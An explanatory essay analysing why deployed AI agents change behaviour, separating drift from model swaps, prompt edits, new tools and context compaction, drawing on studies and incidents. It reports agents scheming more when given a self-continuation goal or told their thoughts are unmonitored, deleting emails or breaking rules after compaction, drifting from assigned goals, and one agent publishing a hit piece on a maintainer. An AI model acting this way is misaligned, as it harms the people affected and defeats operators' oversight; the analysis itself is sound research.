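A model can also do better with another model's history than with its own. On physics problems, a DeepSeek model scored 52.7% with the history of a much smaller Qwen model and 44.9% with its own. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because the length limit cut off fewer of DeepSeek's sessions with the Qwen history (6.3%) than with its own (15.2%). The gain was concentrated in cases where DeepSeek's own history already contained a cut-off session. The result comes from only 20 task sequences, but the replacement model's own history may also affect its behaviour, so its baseline rate can include drift.

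Khraishi and colleagues found that adding one number for the old model and one for the new predicted at least 70% of the variation in the effects of switching models. Across the two benchmarks, the numbers for the old models correlated moderately (about 0.6), but those for the new models correlated only weakly (about 0.2), so if a new model departs from its predecessor's behavior on one kind of task, operators can't assume it will do so on another.

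### Inherited goals

The closest evidence on changes in an agent's goals, as opposed to shorter queries or missed formatting rules, comes from a simulated investment fund. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a system prompt telling it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails that pressed it towards the other goal. A score from 0 to 1 measures how far its investments departed from the assigned goal.

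In one test, the researchers swapped the histories of GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least. The histories came from a phase in which the agent temporarily pursued profits, as instructed, before returning to its main goal of lowering emissions. With GPT-4o mini's history, Sonnet sometimes invested against its main goal, which it had not done in 240 runs with its own history. GPT-4o mini drifted less with Sonnet's history. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap remained between the two models with either history.

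*Inherited Goal Drift* extended the idea to newer models. On their own, they kept to the goal of maximising profits almost perfectly for 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. The researchers then had them take over after step 30 of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it over the next ten steps. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it.

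This is good evidence that a new model can continue an earlier model's departure from the assigned goal, even if it keeps to that goal when it starts clean. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because every takeover in this test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run. The effect also depended on the setting, since only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after the takeover when the researchers repeated the test with an agent that decided the order of patients in an emergency room.

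A further test shows how the old model's actions can outlast its influence on decisions. GPT-4o-mini first bought low-emission stocks under a temporary instruction, and the newer models replaced it ten steps after the agent should have returned to maximising profits. Most of them put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. The score counts all the fund's holdings, so it still showed drift. The paper defends counting this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. But an operator who looked only at new purchases would have seen the drift end with the swap. The shop could face the same ambiguity if A had sent customers discount codes that stayed valid after the swap, because excess discounts would continue even if B granted none.

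### Upgrades that change several things at once

In these experiments, the researchers tried to change little besides the model, but operators who swap models usually change other things too. In *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes using five configurations in three weeks to build one app. He counts them as model swaps, but one kept the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it a million-token context window, while another changed both the model and the product by moving the work to Cursor's cloud agents. During the same month he also ran, and then removed, a check that blocked code changes unless the agent had filed a permit and proof of its tests.

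Two of his models handled that check very differently under the same instruction file. GPT Codex 5.3 included the feature, the permit and the proof in its first commit (a saved set of changes). Composer 2 tended to submit only the feature and add the permit and proof after the check failed, and its slowest task took 23 commits. The tasks were similar but not identical, and one person chose which examples to report, but the contrast suggests that the same instructions can work differently on a new model.

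Operators therefore have good reason to adjust prompts and tools when they upgrade. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed Anthropic's context resets, but Opus 4.5 did not. Keeping the old prompt would make the comparison cleaner, but it would test a combination the operator may never want to use.

When an upgrade changes several parts at once, the overall result doesn't show the effect of each change. Suppose the shop owner installs a new model, rewrites the discount instructions and adds a price-lookup tool on the same day, and excess discounts fall from 15% to 6%. The new model might have raised the rate to 20% under the old instructions. Three changes allow eight combinations of old and new parts, and the owner has observed only two.

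Small prompt edits can determine whether a new model appears to return to its assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT-5-mini did so consistently when the system prompt stated that the agent must use its entire budget, including stocks it already held. Without that statement, it struggled to return to the goal. An operator who clarified the prompt while upgrading the model could easily credit the new model with a correction that also depended on the clearer wording.

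### One swap among several agents

Replacing one agent's model also affects the agents it works with, even if their own configurations have not changed. Suppose three agents share a chat channel and the operator replaces the model behind one of them. The other two now read messages written by a different model. In the formula given earlier, the model term M changes for the first agent and the environment term E changes for the other two. Once those two save some of the new messages in their notes, their history H changes as well.

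A separate log for each agent would show no change for those two on the day of the swap. If they later became more generous with discounts, that might count as drift, although it would not have happened without the swap.

The more agents a group has, the shorter the periods in which no agent's model changes. If each of six agents gets a new model every 60 days and the operator spaces the changes evenly, one agent's model changes every ten days. An analyst who wants data with no swaps anywhere in the group then has ten days of it at a time, compared with 60 for a single agent.

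*Inherited Goal Drift* advises operators who use several agents on a long task to monitor what those agents read, because drift may pass from one to another. Its experiments, like the others above, replaced the model that had written a single history, rather than one member of a group of agents working together. How strongly the effects of a swap spread through such a group remains an open question.

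### Patterns that survive a swap

When a habit persists after the model is replaced, as Grok's catchphrases did at one of the Andon Labs radio stations, it could come from the memory, the system prompt, the tools, the customers or anything that the two models have in common, since all of these stayed the same.

Different models share tendencies often enough to matter. All four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted to some degree. When the prompt only briefly stated the assigned goal of profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both ended with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, each working from a clean start. If an operator replaced one with the other late in a run, the score might change little, but this would be weak evidence that the memory was responsible.

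Timing can sometimes help show whether a tendency carried over through the memory. If the tendency takes weeks to develop, a new model unaffected by the old history should start without it and acquire it gradually, whereas carry-over should be visible on the first turn. Timing doesn't help if both models have the tendency from their first day.

The prompt can produce the same persistence. Arike and colleagues found that stating the goal more forcefully significantly reduced drift in every model they tested, so a weakly worded prompt left in place could lead one model after another to drift. A prompt can also be meant to have a lasting effect. After database triggers (code that a database runs automatically when data changes) had corrupted dates in his app, Meiklejohn banned them in the project's instruction file, and the rule has stayed in place through every later configuration. The rule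 is part of the configuration because the operator wrote it. But if none of the later models adds a trigger, someone who sees only the code might think that the agents had passed on a lesson through their memory.

The habit's survival may even count slightly against the memory explanation. Suppose the shop owner expects the habit to survive a swap 80% of the time if it is stored in memory, and 90% of the time if it comes from a tendency both models share. If the habit does survive, the shared tendency becomes a little more likely than before.

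If a habit disappears at the swap, the old model's weights still may not have been its only cause, because models respond differently to the same history. GPT-5.1 recovered from the same run that Qwen3-235B continued. An operator who saw only the recovery would have thought the history was harmless.

A more direct check is to give B the same requests with an empty memory. If the habit is still there, memory is not necessary to explain it. If it disappears, the memory probably contributed, but B may also be behaving differently because it lacks the order details and shop policies. A fairer comparison would give B a summary that keeps those facts and leaves out A's reasoning and phrasing, provided that someone checks what the summary left out.

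## Edits to instructions, tools and memory handling

An operator can greatly change an agent's behaviour without replacing its model, for example by lowering a reasoning setting, adding a line to the system prompt or altering the rule for deleting old text. None of these changes would appear in a log that records only model names. Anthropic made one change of each kind to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 and later published the dates.

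### Claude Code, March and April 2026

For weeks, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

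On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

The change of 26 March was meant to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool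 choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

| Period | Medium effort by default | Reasoning deleted in resumed sessions | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Yes | No | No |
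| 26 March to 7 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | No | No | Yes |

A programmer who manually set the effort to high and finished every session in one sitting would have seen Claude Code get worse only on 16 April. A colleague who kept the default effort and left sessions open overnight would have seen it get worse on 4 March and again after 26 March, improve on 7 and 10 April, and get worse again on 16 April. Their pooled complaints would show problems from early March to late April with no clear starting date. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which it could not at first distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

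If this account is complete, complaints should have dipped between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three problems was active. The postmortem contains no daily complaint counts to check this against, and people often report a problem days after they encounter it.

The bug also affected some users much more than an average over all users would suggest. Anthropic calls resumed sessions a corner case, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had 11 open when he read the postmortem. He estimates that he types more prompts into resumed sessions than into fresh ones (Willison, 2026).

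Internal tests failed to stop the three changes for different reasons. They detected a slight loss of quality at medium effort, but Anthropic judged the shorter waits worth it. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own daily use, partly because it appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The length limit was tested for several weeks, but the evaluations used showed no loss of quality.

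Engineers found that loss through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Testing both mattered because Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the length limit, so a user who got worse code on 17 April could have blamed either the new model or the limit. The drop in Opus 4.6 can't be due to the new model.

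Ablation can miss an effect that several lines share. If two lines both ask for brief answers, deleting either one may change nothing because the other still applies, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that neither has an effect. Testing every combination would avoid this, but ten lines have 1,024 combinations. The problem applies here because Anthropic says the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

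Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change and to introduce riskier changes gradually. Gradual rollouts should help the company catch a harmful edit early, but they will also make a sudden change in behavior look gradual to outsiders who pool many users' reports.

### What an outside audit could establish

One user group had measured a decline before the postmortem appeared. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo filed the complaint on GitHub and Ben Vanik supplied the data analysis. Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from his data, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

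Its clearest measure is the number of files the agent read per edit. The table lists the weekly figures alongside the changes known from Vanik's account, the postmortem and a public reply by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team.

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default for Opus 4.6 |
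| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default; Claude Code starts hiding its thinking; Vanik starts running many more sessions |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Claude Code now hides all thinking |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Anthropic ships the reasoning-deletion bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Vanik links the decline to the hiding of thinking text. The share of thinking blocks with hidden text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% on 12 March. Cherny replied that this setting affects only what users see, and that Claude may have counted hidden thinking as missing when it analysed transcripts without the thinking text.

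The audit's numbers support Cherny's account of the timing. Vanik estimated the length of the thinking from a signature attached to each block, which correlated with length (0.97) while both were visible. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all thinking was hidden. Nearly all of the fall had happened by late February, before the thinking was hidden. Similarly, about three-quarters of the drop in reading between the weeks of 2 February and 30 March had happened by the week of 16 February.

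That early drop also suggests that the postmortem does not fully explain the audit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, while noting that the postmortem does not verify every claim. But the earliest of those causes dates from March, after the February drop. A likelier candidate for the drop is adaptive thinking, in which the model sets its own thinking length. It became the default on 9 February, the day after Vanik's baseline for thinking length ends.

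Vanik's setup also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and his requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Different projects may require different amounts of reading. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, some of which did research for a main agent, so the reading figures also depend on how the analysis counted the subagents' work.

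One of the most striking results in the audit may be an artifact of measurement. Vanik wrote a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the agent to keep working. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to these phrases, so the earlier zero means little unless he also ran the script over the older logs, which the audit does not mention. The script also changed the agent's configuration by giving it a new instruction each time it fired.

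The audit is good evidence that this agent worked differently in March than in early February. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, which is far too large a change to be chance across thousands of edits. The audit does not show the cause, because the possible causes overlapped, and it ended before the length limit was introduced. Claude Code had settings for both effort and adaptive thinking, so Vanik could have tested either one by changing it in half of his parallel sessions and comparing the two halves.

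### Sudden changes in Grok

Edits to instructions can change an agent's apparent character as well as its competence. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X from its own account, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever users asked. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made the change, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that it bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident that February. xAI restored the prompt and published Grok's prompts on GitHub.

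In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler after xAI had made two edits close enough together to be confused. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed the published instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update restored a set of discarded instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Someone relying on the published prompts would have suspected the weekend edit, and the two edits may have acted together.

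xAI said that it had found the responsible lines by ablation. Willison (2025) reproduces them: one told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, one told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and one told it to reply like a human. The instruction to reflect the tone is especially relevant to drift. An agent that mirrors the posts it reads will become more hostile as a thread does, and an observer would see a gradual change that follows the conversation. The conversation does cause it, but only because of a line that somebody added.

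These accounts come from xAI, which has an interest in blaming a stray edit, and outsiders cannot repeat its ablations. Still, the onset within hours fits a prompt change better than slow accumulation. Wccftech reports that xAI also called the July cause independent of the underlying language model, although another model might have responded differently to the same prompt lines.

### The effect of one added sentence, or one added tool

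A controlled experiment better shows how much a single edit can change an agent's behaviour. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal at odds with its task. Each of their 400 scenarios gives the agent files, tools and an ordinary task that it can complete honestly. The researchers add or remove parts of the instructions and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

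Without any additions, four models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. When the instructions also stated a long-term goal, such as ensuring the agent's continued deployment, the rate rose to between 74% and 81%. Pressure alone, such as a threat to end the agent's contract if it found nothing, added between 2 and 8.5 percentage points.

Other edits had effects an operator would be unlikely to predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 76% of runs with only the goal added, but in 63% when the setup also hinted at how to pursue it. When the researchers told agents that someone was monitoring their actions but not their thoughts, scheming rose by about five percentage points in the three closed models tested. With about 400 runs per condition, that is only 1.6 to 1.8 standard errors for any one model, assuming the two sets of runs are independent. The increase is suggestive because it appeared in all three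 models.

These percentages can't be used to estimate rates in deployed agents. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given both a goal and a hint, which raises every rate in the study, including the rate when neither was added. Another model simulated the tool outputs, and the agents tested are much less capable than current ones.

The judge, a Qwen model that decided which runs counted as scheming, may also be unreliable. Against human labels, it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that were scheming) and perfect recall (it missed no scheming). These figures can occur together only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the check gives no evidence that it can recognise a run without scheming. The jump of about 50 points after the addition of a goal is probably too large to be a judging error, but a difference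 of five points might not be.

The study did not vary the tools, so it gives no comparable number for their effect. Suppose the shop's agent would approve refunds above the owner's limit in 10% of cases, but a human has to process every refund and stops all those above the limit. In month three the owner adds a tool that lets the agent pay refunds directly. Excess refunds then rise from zero to 10%, even though the agent is no more inclined to approve them than before. Operators of public runs have also added tools partway through. Andon Labs gave web search to its radio host DJ GPT, and Project Vend's shopkeeping agent received new tools.

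A new tool also leaves traces in the agent's history. If the owner removes the refund tool a month later, the agent's notes may still record dozens of generous refunds as normal practice. A new tool can also distort a measurement. If Vanik had installed a code-search tool that returned the relevant lines directly, his agent would have opened fewer files for each edit without being any less careful.

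### Summaries under a fixed rule, and changes to the rule

Compaction can make an agent break an instruction it had followed until then. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while it had the full conversation. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

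The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred partly because a summary can also redefine the task. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary changed the task from making suggestions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

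Nobody changed the configuration during these sessions. An instruction typed into the conversation is part of the history, unlike one in the system prompt. The summarising rule was in force from the first turn, and the behaviour changed after the history grew long enough to trigger it, so this is drift. It is not evidence of new values, because the agent was still trying to do its job and had only lost an instruction.

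Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same effect with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while they could read it in the full conversation, but broke rules in 30% of runs after one compaction. In a further test, violations rose from zero to 78% after four compactions. A chart of such a run would show conduct getting steadily worse even though nobody had changed the configuration. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry.

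A change to the summarising rule, by contrast, is a configuration change, and operators can easily overlook it. Many scaffolds let one model write the summaries and another do the work. Chen combined three models in both roles and measured how often the agent broke a rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
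| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

If an operator kept GLM as the agent but switched the summarizer from GLM to DeepSeek, violations would rise from 7% to 53%, and a log of the agent's model would show no change. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. But the agent seems to matter too, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% across agents (first row). Each cell contains only 15 runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

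The summariser's settings matter as well as its model. When Chen cut the maximum length of a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Wang and colleagues compared two widely used summarising prompts. One kept more instructions in tool-use and research sessions, by 14.5 points on average, while the other kept slightly more in long chats. Summaries also kept fewer instructions when the original text was longer, so changing the length at which compaction starts could affect an agent's behaviour too.

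The rates would probably be lower in many real deployments. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, and Wang and colleagues built some of their long conversations by joining unrelated ones, which probably makes a summariser more likely to drop an instruction from the beginning.

The Claude Code bug involved both drift and a configuration change. Within an affected session, the faulty rule stayed the same while the reasoning disappeared turn by turn, so the decline during that session was drift. The difference between sessions before and after 26 March came from a configuration change. An analyst with only transcripts from the first week of April would find the drift but not the edit that made it possible.

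Restoring an old summarising rule may not restore the old behaviour. If the shop switches to shorter summaries in month three and they omit the limit on discounts, returning to longer summaries in month four cannot bring the limit back, because the new summaries draw on text that no longer contains it. Since undoing the change didn't help, the owner might rule it out as the cause and conclude that the agent drifted on its own.

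Whether a memory reset counts as a configuration change depends on whether it was part of the original setup. If the scaffold has cleared the memory every Sunday since the first day, the resets are part of the configuration, and a pattern that builds up each week and disappears on Monday is drift. A reset that the owner orders on day 40 is an intervention and counts as a configuration change, because the agent no longer works from the memory it had built up. If the agent's discounts then return to their original level, the deleted memory probably contributed to the rise, unless the owner ordered the reset after an unusually bad week, when discounts might have fallen anyway.

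### Instructions the agent can rewrite

When agents edit their own instruction files, it is harder to tell who made each change. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the proposal. The agent behind the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, so it could edit its instruction file, SOUL.md.

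The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and rotated between several AI models.

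Shambaugh described the attack early on as the work of an autonomous agent, for example in the forensics instalment of his *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In a later post that Slashdot quotes, he put the chance that a human had posed as the agent at 5%. He thought it most likely that the agent had written and published the attack on its own, and that its soul file "was primed for drama". But neither the file nor the operator's account shows which lines the operator wrote and which the agent added, so a combative line could have got there in several ways.

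| Origin of the line | What the resulting behaviour is |
|---|---|
| The operator wrote it before the run | An effect of the original configuration |
| The operator added it during the run | An effect of a configuration change |
| The operator told the agent to add it | An effect of a configuration change, although the agent made the edit |
| The agent added it because of its own experiences, under one unchanged configuration | Drift |
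| The agent added it under one model, and another model later acted on it | Carry-over |

When an operator tells the agent to add a line to its file, the edit history is misleading because it records the agent making a change that the operator decided on. This happens if a shop owner writes "be firmer with customers, and put that in your file" and the agent saves the new line. A looser remark is harder to classify. If the owner only complains that a customer took advantage of the shop, and the agent responds by adding a rule about suspicious customers, the agent has chosen the rule. The complaint is then one of the agent's experiences, but an analyst still needs to know about it.

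A self-edit counts as drift when the agent chose its content in response to its own history, the rest of the configuration stayed the same until the behaviour changed, and the edit caused that change. Permission to edit the file is part of the configuration. If the operator has asked the agent to revise its file every night since the first day, the revisions can be drift, but if the operator first made that request in month two, any change that follows from the revisions also depends on that decision.

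Testing the third condition requires a comparison, such as running the same agent in the same situation with the older version of its file. Even if the new behavior persists, the edit may have been its original cause. Tallam's cautious agent kept much of its decisive manner from memory after he restored its self-description.

No published comparison shows how the agent MJ Rathbun would have responded to a rejection in its first days, so its hostility may not have been a change. Even if the agent wrote the decisive line itself, the operator rotated models, so the hostility could count as drift only if the edit and the blog post both fell within a single period when the operator kept the same model.

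## Four AI radio stations set against the dates of their changes

In December 2025, Andon Labs handed four internet radio stations to AI agents, each built on a different developer's model. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 13 May 2026) describes how the hosts changed over the following five months. One took up corporate jargon, another turned to labour activism, and a third kept repeating the same weather report.

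Each agent started with $20 and a prompt to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The prompt added: "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." The agents bought songs, planned shows, wrote the commentary between songs and read posts on X. For the first months they worked in a simple loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X. The repeated phrases suggest that the scaffold kept earlier commentary in the context. If so, each agent could see many of its previous pieces when it wrote a new one.

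The post gives dates and daily word counts, so a reader can compare many of the changes with the model in use at the time.

### Which model was on air

Andon Labs calls the hosts DJ Claude, DJ GPT, DJ Gemini and DJ Grok. Each kept its name when the model behind it changed.

| Station and host | Model | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies, DJ Claude | Claude Haiku 4.5 | December to late April |
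| | Claude Opus 4.7 | From late April |
| OpenAIR, DJ GPT | Earlier GPT model | December to about the end of April |
| | GPT-5.5 | From about the end of April |
| Backlink Broadcast, DJ Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 to 17 December |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December to 28 April |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | From 30 April |
| Grok and Roll Radio, DJ Grok | Earlier Grok model | December to 11 March |
| | Grok 4.20 | 11 March to about 2 May |
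| | Grok 4.3 | From about 2 May |

All four stations changed models between about 28 April and 2 May. When the post appeared, 154 days after DJ Gemini's first broadcast, the newest models had been on air for about two weeks, or a tenth of the run. The post opens by naming those four models as the ones running the stations. That was true in May, but readers could easily credit them with everything the earlier models did.

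### Changes under a single model

DJ Gemini's broadcasts first turned odd before any model swap. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the warm early ones and the macabre ones that followed. Andon Labs considered DJ Gemini arguably the best of the four hosts in its first week, but 96 hours after the launch it was already pairing historical disasters with pop songs. It followed an account of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with "Timber" by Pitbull and Ke$ha, and its reasoning shows it chose the song for the line "it's going down". Andon Labs describes the host as grasping for content. If so, this was drift, because the agent's earlier broadcasts limited what it had left to say.

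The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" is a stronger case. Gemini 3 Flash took over on 17 December, and the phrase first appeared on 6 January. DJ Gemini used it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January. By February, nearly all its commentary followed one template, with the same paragraph structure and sign-off. If the new model had been prone to using the phrase from the start, it would probably have done so in its first days. A 20-day delay and then a steep rise would be expected if the agent produced the phrase by chance and then copied it from its own earlier commentary.

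The swap may still have mattered. Andon Labs reports that jargon such as "structural recalibration" began to appear after Gemini 3 Flash took over, so that model may have been more likely to develop this habit of speech. If so, the catchphrase would be drift, but Gemini 3 Pro might never have developed it.

Under Haiku 4.5, DJ Claude's language became religious and later activist. *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, dates the activist phase from 8 January, when DJ Claude searched for news about Renee Good, whom a US immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis. DJ Claude's daily use of the word "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383. It also spent the rest of its budget on protest songs, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it called the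 system "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to immigration justice organisations.

The figure of 6,383 amounts to one "accountability" every 13.5 seconds, day and night, on a station that also played music, so the count may include text that the agent wrote but never broadcast. Even so, an increase that large is unlikely to be a counting error. A model swap can't explain the change in vocabulary either, because Haiku 4.5 used both vocabularies.

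DJ Grok's broadcasts contained `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that language models often put around the final answer to a maths problem. Its use rose from 9 to 186 times a day while the station ran on a single model. The Decoder attributes this to a failure to separate internal reasoning from public output. That would explain why the command was broadcast at all, but not why it became about 20 times as common. The model copying the command from its history would explain the rise, as would a change in how the scaffold extracted the spoken text from the model's replies.

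### What else could have caused them

A model's configuration or environment can change while its name stays the same. DJ Claude's turn to activism coincided with a large news story. One of its broadcasts introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" with an account of tear gas and clashes in Minneapolis that day. Some of the increase in its use of "accountability" from December to January may have been ordinary reporting, since a human presenter who followed the news would also have said the word more often.

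Andon Labs calls the choice of this event "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have radicalised the host around another cause. That may be right, but testing it would require running the station again with different news. Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* reports that DJ GPT covered the same killing in several broadcasts without naming the victim. The news alone therefore did not force an activist response. The comparison is limited because DJ GPT ran on a different model and, for part of the run, had no web search.

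Andon Labs also sent DJ Claude automatic messages of encouragement when it tried to quit, to keep the station going. DJ Claude treated them as coming from an authority figure and grew more defiant. If Andon Labs added the messages in response to the attempts to quit, they were a configuration change, and the later defiance was partly a reaction to it. If the scaffold had been set to send them since December, they were part of the original configuration, and the defiance could count as drift. The dates of the messages would settle which it was. In either case, the agent was repeatedly encouraged to continue after it had objected, which is a fairly unusual situation.

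The stations also did not have the same tools throughout. DJ GPT received web search partway through the run, and Andon Labs does not say when the other hosts had access. In the best-known contrast between the stations, DJ GPT mentioned real political figures or institutions 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times, while every other host passed 100 on several days. DJ GPT's counts may be low partly because it could not search the news for part of the run.

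Andon Labs also tried to change at least one host's manner. In the Hacker News thread *We let AIs run radio stations*, a listener complained that DJ Gemini kept mentioning its tip jar. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, replied that they had tried to give it "the vibe of a CEO rather than a beggar". He did not say when, or whether this meant editing the prompt. The instructions in force by spring may therefore have differed from the identical starting prompts emphasized in most accounts.

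Commenters in the same discussion raised two further doubts. One asked whether the scaffold might have caused DJ Gemini's fixation on its catchphrase. If a tool or a playlist file had "manifest" in its name, for instance, the phrase would have come from the configuration, even if its spread came from the history. Another pointed out that Andon Labs ran each setup only once, so the outcomes could be "the destination of a random walk of topics". A random walk through a model's own earlier topics would still be drift, because accumulated history causes the change, but the possibility weakens any claim about what Claude or Gemini generally becomes after five months. A second DJ Claude with the same model, prompt and tools might have settled on a different topic.

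### Changes that arrived with a tool or a model

On the day DJ GPT received web search, the median length of its broadcasts fell from about 700 characters to under 100. Gradual drift would be unlikely to produce such a sudden drop on exactly that day, so the most likely cause is the new tool or something else Andon Labs changed with it.

It is less clear how the new tool shortened the broadcasts. A median can also exaggerate the change. If DJ GPT had written 40 pieces of 700 characters a day and then added 60 links of 80 characters, the median would have fallen from 700 to 80 even though the host had not dropped a single long piece. Gizmodo compares the broadcasts to a mix of short fiction and slam poetry, whereas The Indian Express' *Can AI replace radio hosts?* mentions a few half-hearted sentences between songs. These descriptions fit the two periods, so each may be accurate for a different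 part of the run.

DJ Grok fell almost silent after Grok 4.3 replaced Grok 4.20. Only about 3% of the 5,404 messages it generated contained spoken text. Andon Labs thought it sounded more human than ever when it did speak.

The percentage is hard to interpret by itself because Andon Labs also moved all four stations to a new scaffold at some point. Under the old loop, writing commentary was one of four repeated steps. The new scaffold lets the hosts send emails and manage longer tasks, none of which goes on air. If an agent wrote 160 pieces of commentary in 640 messages under the old loop, adding 4,760 messages of office work would reduce commentary from 25% to 3% of its messages, even if it wrote the same amount of commentary.

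Judging by the absolute numbers, DJ Grok probably did speak less. According to Bug, the 5,404 messages came from a single week, which makes about 23 spoken pieces a day. Andon Labs reports that in an earlier period DJ Grok gave a weather line every three minutes, which would come to 480 a day. The new model, the new scaffold or both could have caused the drop.

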